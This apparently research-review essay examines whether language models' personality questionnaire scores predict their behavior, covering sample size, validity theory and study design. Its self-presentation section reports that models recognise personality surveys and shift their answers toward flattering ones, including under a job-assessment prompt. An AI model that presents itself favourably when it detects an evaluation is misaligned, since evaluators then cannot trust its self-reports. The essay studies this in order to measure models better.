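A study needs about 194 models to detect a correlation of .20, which is about the highest psychologists find between self-reports and laboratory tasks. It needs about 33 to detect a correlation of .47, the figure for intentions and behavior in humans. A study of 25 models can detect only correlations of about .53 or higher, and a study of 11 can detect only those of about .76 or higher.

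If the true correlation is .20, a study of 25 models has about a 16 percent chance of a significant result, so we should expect it not to find one. A correlation across 25 models has to reach about .40 to be significant, so any significant result would overstate the true value at least twofold. Averaging over several traits helps. Contreras's average over five factors has an upper limit of .18, which is much more informative than the result for any one factor.

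Noise in the behavioral measure increases the required sample size further. If the measure has a reliability of .5, a true correlation of .20 shrinks to an observed correlation of about .14, and the study needs about 390 cases instead of 194.

These numbers assume independent cases. Thirty personas played by one model aren't independent, because the same training shapes all of them. Each additional persona says something about that model but little about models in general. For a correlation that pools everything, a rough correction is

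effective cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × s × t)

Here *m* is the number of cases per model, and *s* and *t* are the shares of the variation in scores and in behavior that lie between models. In the June study's persona condition, *s* was about .35 for Big Five scores and *t* was about .80 for the card task. The 330 combinations of model and persona therefore count as about 36 independent cases (330 ÷ 9.1). The true number may be even lower, because all 11 models played the same 30 characters.

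Calculating a separate correlation for each model avoids that problem but leaves the underlying one, since the models may differ from one another. For sycophancy in the same conversation, Kocielnik and colleagues report an average correlation of .47, with an interval from .39 to .53 that treats every observation as a separate case. Their alternative regression treats each model's observations as a cluster and gives a coefficient of .53, with an interval from .09 to .98. The two methods estimate slightly different quantities, but the second interval is over six times as wide and is the better guide to how a twelfth model would behave.

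Models aren't fully independent, because those from one developer share data and training methods. In the factor analysis, Contreras gave each of a model's 15 runs a weight of 1/15, so the 375 rows of data counted as 25 cases, one per model.

### Scores that hardly differ

A correlation also shrinks when the scores cover only a narrow range, an effect psychologists call range restriction. Sakai and colleagues' human comparison figures imply a standard deviation of about .72 for agreeableness, more than five times the .13 between runs of one model. If agreeableness affected the model's behavior as it does people's, with the same slope and the same scatter around it, a correlation of .20 over the human range would fall to about .04 over the range of one model's runs. Detecting that would take more than 5,000 runs, even with a perfectly reliable questionnaire.

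Han and colleagues found that instruction tuning reduced the variability of Big Five scores by 40 percent. They describe the tuned profiles as more stable, which helps when comparing one model with another. Within a single model, though, less variation in the scores makes it harder to detect a correlation with behavior.

Comparing different models doesn't always widen the range of scores. All 25 models in Contreras's study scored between 1.01 and 1.98 for deference on a 1-to-5 scale, so the questionnaire could only measure differences in how strongly their answers denied deference.

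Kocielnik and colleagues ruled out limited variation in scores as the reason the Big Five failed to predict behavior, because no same-session scores were stuck at either end of the scale and the models differed clearly from one another. That answers the concern about comparing models, but their main correlations are within models, where the spread of scores was small. A small spread can weaken a correlation. Persona prompts can widen the spread, but they can also push it well beyond the human range, as in the study of social media posts, which makes the correlation look stronger than a human one.

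### Tasks that nobody tried on people

Han and colleagues didn't test people on versions of the tasks, so when a questionnaire score failed to predict a model's behavior on a task, the task may have been a poor measure of the trait.

Yang and colleagues did test their tasks on people. They also checked that each trait's decisions correlated more strongly with that trait's questionnaire score than with the scores for the other four traits. This check matters because the traits overlap. In their human sample, for instance, extraversion and neuroticism correlated at −.44. However, they tested two of the 11 tasks on only 47 people. They also assume, as they acknowledge, that a decision that reveals a trait in a person also reveals it in a model.

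Measures that need no human judgment also require checking. Contreras had a program count phrases that signal refusal, and self-reported guardedness correlated with the count at .39. This would modestly support the questionnaire if the count measured guardedness, but the people who read the replies rated models with more of these phrases as *less* guarded (−.42). The program was apparently counting polite deflections, and Contreras rightly declined to interpret the result.

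### Measures that share a source

Two measures can agree because researchers collected them in the same way, which is called common-method bias. This could be why self-reported responsiveness matched model judges' ratings better than it matched human ratings. Adding more judges wouldn't fix it, because judges with the same bias will agree with one another. Yang and colleagues checked their judge against human raters on a set of responses, half of which were written by people. The published figures combine the two halves, so they don't show whether the judge rates models' responses more generously than people's.

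In the October study, Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that, inside a model, a steering direction built from descriptions of people may share features with questionnaire items even when the wording is different. If so, steering would change the model's answers partly because the items also describe people.

Using different formats to measure personality and behavior can also hide a real relation between them. Contreras notes that a rating scale may put a model into a survey-taking mode that it never enters in ordinary chat. A mismatch between questionnaire scores and behavior would then come from the difference in format, and it might appear even if the model were describing itself in both formats.

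### A fair test

A fair test of native personality would compare models with one another and count each model once. It would include at least 33 models, from as many developers as possible, and use a questionnaire about specific behaviors, for which human research suggests a correlation near .47 is possible. The Big Five could be included for comparison, but testing them properly would take about 194 models, and even Zhao and colleagues assembled only 80. Fine-tuned variants could make up the number, but the study would then test induced personality instead.

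Each model would answer the questionnaire many times, each time in a new conversation, and about half of the items in each final scale would be reverse-keyed. Researchers would measure behavior in separate conversations, using many situations for each trait. Before testing any model on the tasks, they would give the tasks and the same questionnaire to people, then repeat this with a new group to check that the correlations hold up. They would use the human correlation on these tasks as the benchmark.

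When fixed rules can't score a behavior, people should rate it without knowing which model wrote each response. Collecting enough ratings is affordable. Contreras's ratings of verbosity had a reliability of .31 with about 37 ratings per model, and by the standard formula for averaging, about 330 per model would raise that to .80. For 33 models, that is about 10,900 ratings, which would cost around $4,500 at the $2.50 Contreras paid for each session of six ratings.

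A second part of the study could vary personas and analyze the results within each model. The regression would include the prompt, so a score would count as predictive only if it improved on predictions from the prompt alone.

The researchers would register the traits, tasks and expected directions of the effects in advance, and calculate uncertainty by resampling all of a developer's models together instead of single runs. They would then fit the relation between scores and behavior on some developers' models and use it to predict how other developers' models behave. The questionnaire would count as predictive if those predictions were closer to the models' actual behavior than guessing the average for every model.

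## What a gap means for trait measurement

Even if a large, well-designed study finds that questionnaire scores don't predict behavior, it may not show why. The scores might not measure a trait, or they might measure one that the behavioral tasks miss. Psychologists call this a problem of validity and have long argued about how to tell which explanation is right.

### When a score measures a trait

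Nobody can check an anxiety score against a person's true level of anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, therefore proposed testing such scores against a theory. In one of their examples, a score correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. This correlation is enough to predict sweating, but the test might measure academic ambition instead of anxiety. A theory of anxiety also predicts how the score relates to other things, such as friends' ratings of tenseness, and each successful prediction makes it more believable that the test measures anxiety.

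Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives the example of a heart rate monitor that may display a number when attached to a robot arm, even though the robot has no pulse.

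Under this rule, a correlation with behavior is neither necessary nor sufficient for a test to be valid. A persona prompt can make a model's answers and behavior agree even if the model has no lasting trait, and a score can measure a real trait that has little to do with a particular task. Newton points out in *The importance of ideas* that the rule even allows a valid test to be useless, because the trait may affect the score much less than noise and other influences do.

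The most direct evidence would come from changing a trait and checking whether the answers change. The experiment that trained models on risky choices comes close, since the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. But steering models along the directions derived from their own choices in card and balloon games hardly changed their answers, so the evidence on risk is mixed.

### Consistent answers without a trait

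Anything that affects all of a model's answers in the same way will make them consistent. Meyer and colleagues separate traits from one such influence with a model of a single answer:

answer = m + k × (trait − m) + bias + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, and k is 1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Bias is a tendency to give high or low ratings whatever the item is about.

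Suppose two language models fill in a neuroticism questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5. Model A has a trait level of 4 and no bias, so it averages 4 on items like "I worry about things" and 2 on reverse-keyed items like "I keep my cool". Model B has a trait level of 3 and a bias of 1, so it averages 4 on both. A questionnaire with only ordinary items would give both models a neuroticism score of 4, and both would look consistent.

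The two kinds of items together can show what causes the differences between respondents. If it is mostly the trait, respondents who average higher on ordinary items will average lower on reverse-keyed ones. If it is mostly bias, the two averages will rise together. The correlation between them was between −.69 and −.82 in 20,993 people, depending on the trait, and between .61 and .81 in 56 models. Under the formula above,

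share of variation due to bias = (1 + correlation) ÷ 2

For neuroticism, this gives a bias share of 84 percent in models, or (1 + .68) ÷ 2, and 9 percent in people, or (1 − .82) ÷ 2. Across the Big Five, bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation in models and 9 to 16 percent in people. Five models gave the same answer to every item, but without them the correlations still imply a bias share of 78 to 87 percent in models.

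These figures mainly describe small open models. The ten proprietary models had about as much bias as a typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion.

Bias cancels out of the final score if half of the items are reverse-keyed, so it can't explain why a balanced questionnaire fails to predict behavior. But the remaining differences between models are small, so they are hard to relate to anything else.

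*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, describes two more sources of consistency. Models that chose a rating early tended to reuse it for similarly worded items, even when those items measured something else. Models with a detailed persona sometimes reduced it to one idea, such as "hardworking", and rated two different kinds of job performance alike. In both cases the answers are consistent because the model ignored a distinction the questionnaire was meant to measure.

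### Four explanations

When a prediction fails, according to Cronbach and Meehl, the test may not measure the trait, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may not have tested it properly. For language models, there are four main explanations of the gap between answers and behavior. More than one may be true, but they differ on what should narrow it:

| Explanation | What should narrow the gap |
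|---|---|
| Models have learned to present themselves well | Disguising the questions or removing the flattering option |
| The tasks are poor measures of the traits | Using tasks that reveal the traits in people |
| Models have narrow tendencies and no broad traits | Asking about the exact behavior |
| Questionnaires and tasks put models in different states | Measuring both under the same conditions |

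### Trained self-presentation

Training may teach a model to describe itself as a good assistant would, whatever it goes on to do. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models 100 Big Five items in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch. GPT-4's average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, depended heavily on the size of the batch:

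| Trait | One item at a time | 20 items at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

Every score moved in the socially desirable direction, by an average of 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. A larger batch contains more of the questionnaire, so a model is more likely to identify it. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey shifted its scores about as much as showing it five items, even when the prompt contained only one item. The answers were also internally consistent, with Cronbach's alpha above .8 for each trait.

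Part of the shift seems to come from a tendency to agree, because the shift was 0.76 points when all the items were positively keyed and 0.37 when all were reverse-keyed. Averaging the two cancels the kind of bias Meyer and colleagues describe and leaves a shift of roughly 0.57 points toward desirable answers.

Newer models respond to subtler cues. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026), seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.3, chose between responses to about 1,000 situations for each Dark Triad trait. One prompt said that the answers were private, while another described an assessment for a job at a psychological treatment center. The job prompt didn't ask the models to make a good impression, but most chose fewer Machiavellian and narcissistic responses under it than under the private one. Cronbach and Meehl regarded a change in answers between telling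 the truth and trying to impress an employer as evidence of a limit on a test's validity.

However, the job description may have worked as a persona prompt. A model that plays a caring professional might also act more kindly, in which case its answers would not be misleading. Popa and colleagues didn't measure behavior separately, so their experiment can't distinguish the two possibilities.

Self-presentation could explain why larger Qwen3 models described themselves in more flattering terms without making correspondingly better decisions, and why disguising questionnaire items made models' answers less consistent. It also fits a pattern in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi et al., 2025), which compared models' questionnaire answers with their replies to users' questions. In all eight models, power ranked higher among the values in the replies than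 on the longer questionnaire. Conscientiousness never ranked higher in the replies than on the questionnaire.

Flattering answers alone wouldn't produce a weak correlation, though. If training added 0.8 points to every model's agreeableness score, the models would stay in the same order and the correlation with behavior would not change. Self-presentation weakens the correlation only if some models do it more than others or if it pushes their scores to the end of the scale. The amount seems to vary between models. When Salecha and colleagues asked ten items at a time instead of one, scores shifted by 0.12 points for Llama 2 and 0.71 for GPT-4.

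Self-presentation also doesn't account for most of the differences that Meyer and colleagues found. It would lead a model to agree with flattering items and reject unflattering ones, which their method would count as a trait, not as bias. Contreras took some precautions against self-presentation, such as not asking models to admit doing something "unnecessarily", because they uniformly denied it. The resulting scores still barely predicted behavior.

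A better test could use a questionnaire from Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. They paired almost equally desirable statements about different traits and asked which was more accurate, so that neither choice was more flattering. Nine models answered as 50 characters with known trait levels, once honestly and once trying to make the best possible impression. Trying to impress changed these scores much less than it changed scores on ordinary rating scales, and the scores still largely matched the assigned traits. If self-presentation causes the gap, these scores should predict behavior better than rating-scale scores do, but Okada and colleagues compared them only with the assigned traits.

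### Poor behavioral tasks

A questionnaire can be a better measure than the task researchers use to check it. Cronbach and Meehl compare this to the history of the thermometer. People first judged temperature by touch, and they believed thermometers partly because the readings roughly agreed with touch. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, and nobody now rejects a reading because an object feels warmer. Risk questionnaires given to people are likewise more stable than risk tasks.

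The tasks given to language models have serious flaws. For example, if a gambling task always lists the risky option as B, a model that tends to pick B will look like a risk-taker. Meyer and colleagues found that models' choices were no longer consistent when tasks balanced the position of the risky option. But ordinary questionnaires had the same problem, so this finding doesn't show that questionnaire answers are sound.

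If poor tasks cause the gap between models' questionnaire scores and their behavior, the gap should narrow on tasks where people's behavior matches their scores, but so far it hasn't. Yang and colleagues kept only such tasks, yet the average correlation between scores and decisions across 14 models was about zero. Song and colleagues similarly found that people's questionnaire scores slightly predicted which replies they identified with, so the replies had some connection to the questionnaires.

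Human risk questionnaires also have support from outside the laboratory, because they agree with people's reports of how often they smoke or gamble. The closest equivalent for language models is the record of what agents do at work, which Big Five scores didn't clearly predict either. None of these studies tested enough models to rule out a correlation as small as the human one.

Psychological testing of humans isn't a perfect standard either. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown because few researchers test it as Cronbach and Meehl recommended. Still, a researcher who blames the task whenever a questionnaire fails to predict behavior can never discover that the questionnaire is wrong. Cronbach and Meehl accept that a researcher may trust a test over a theory, but warn that "this way lies delusion"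 unless the researcher then tests a better theory.

### Narrow tendencies

A model may have consistent habits that apply only in particular situations. For example, it could hedge its answers to medical questions and be reckless in card games, without having any general level of caution. This would explain why steering directions from one risk game kept only 7 percent of their effect in another, and why Kocielnik and colleagues got better predictions from questions about specific intentions than from the Big Five.

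However, the specific questions predicted behavior best when the model could still see its answers. Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish between a stable feature of the model shaping both the answer and the behavior, and the visible answer shaping the behavior. Only the first is evidence of a tendency, even a narrow one. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from .47 to about zero once the model could no longer see its answers. Contreras also asked about specific chatbot habits and found almost no relation to behavior, so specific questions narrow the gap less than this explanation suggests.

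The evidence also doesn't show that broad traits are absent. Models' answers often don't fit the structure that psychologists find in people's answers, but *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) argues that the method may be at fault. It cites a study that measured values from models' free writing and largely recovered the relationships between values that Schwartz's theory predicts. Another study added choices in detailed scenarios to the questionnaire and found sensible relationships between traits, including a strong negative correlation between agreeableness and the Dark Triad.

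There is also behavioral evidence of broader tendencies. Zhao and colleagues found agent habits that were similar across tasks, and five of the six models that Sun and colleagues tested ranked in the same order of boldness across three very different tasks. These tendencies may not match the Big Five, but they extend beyond one game. People's choices in different risk tasks are also only weakly related, but few psychologists would conclude from this that people have no lasting attitudes to risk.

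### Different states

In their October 2026 steering study, Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that a questionnaire and a task may put a model in different internal states. If so, a model's questionnaire answer could conflict with its choice in a game even though each accurately reflects the model at the time. They cite Meyer and colleagues for this idea. That paper is mainly about response bias, but it does report that a model's bias is steadier within questionnaires or within tasks than between the two.

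If different states cause the gap between answers and behavior, measuring both under the same conditions should narrow it. The two did agree better when measured in the same conversation, but partly because the answers changed the behavior. The steering study avoided this by making the same change to the model's activations in separate sessions, and the trait descriptions still changed the answers but not the choices. This is evidence that different states aren't the whole explanation, but it isn't decisive because the prompts and the rest of the model's activations still differed.

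Even if the explanation is right, the questionnaire doesn't measure a trait, because a trait lasts from one situation to the next. Cronbach and Meehl note that when a temporary influence can change scores a great deal, the scores reveal a limited amount about a person's typical behavior. Users rarely give a chatbot a personality questionnaire before asking it for help, so an accurate description of the state the questionnaire puts the model in would be of little use to them.

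### Different causes for different behaviors

The June 2026 experiment suggests that the explanation for a gap depends on the behavior. The models said they intended to avoid bias, but their word associations stayed the same whether or not the questionnaire was in view. A change of state is unlikely to explain this gap, but self-presentation is a plausible explanation.

For sycophancy, behavior varied much more between conversations than stated intentions did, which better fits the explanation that the two reflect different states. In the card game, neither gave consistent results when repeated, so poor measurement could explain much of the gap. Disguising the questions might therefore help with bias without improving predictions of sycophancy.

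### What scores can still be used for

*Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences* (Bandalos, 2018) quotes a professional standard that defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support interpretations of test scores "for proposed uses of tests". A score can therefore be good enough for one purpose but not another.

A developer can use a questionnaire to check whether a persona prompt has changed how a model describes itself, and doesn't need to test whether the scores predict behavior. But the questionnaire must be given the same way each time. Presenting 20 items at a time instead of one raised GPT-4's agreeableness score by 0.77 points, which a developer could easily mistake for the effect of a new prompt.

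Developers can also compare scores before and after an update. A sudden rise in Machiavellianism would be a good reason to test the new version for deception. Cronbach and Meehl allow a test to be used this way before its validity is established, as a source of suggestions to confirm with other evidence. Researchers who study self-presentation can use the scores too, since they want to measure how scores change from a private setting to a job application.

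Questionnaire scores alone can't support a claim about what a model will do. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports that models have coherent and fairly stable psychological profiles, and concludes that alignment appears to shape "safety-oriented behavioral styles". But the study leaves testing whether the scores match behavior outside its scope, so its evidence for stable answers can't support a conclusion about safe behavior.

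A low Machiavellianism score is not evidence that a model is safe as a financial adviser, and a high conscientiousness score doesn't show that an agent will check its work. A test validated for one use isn't automatically valid for another. Evidence that agreeableness scores predict rude replies, for example, would not show that they predict sycophancy.
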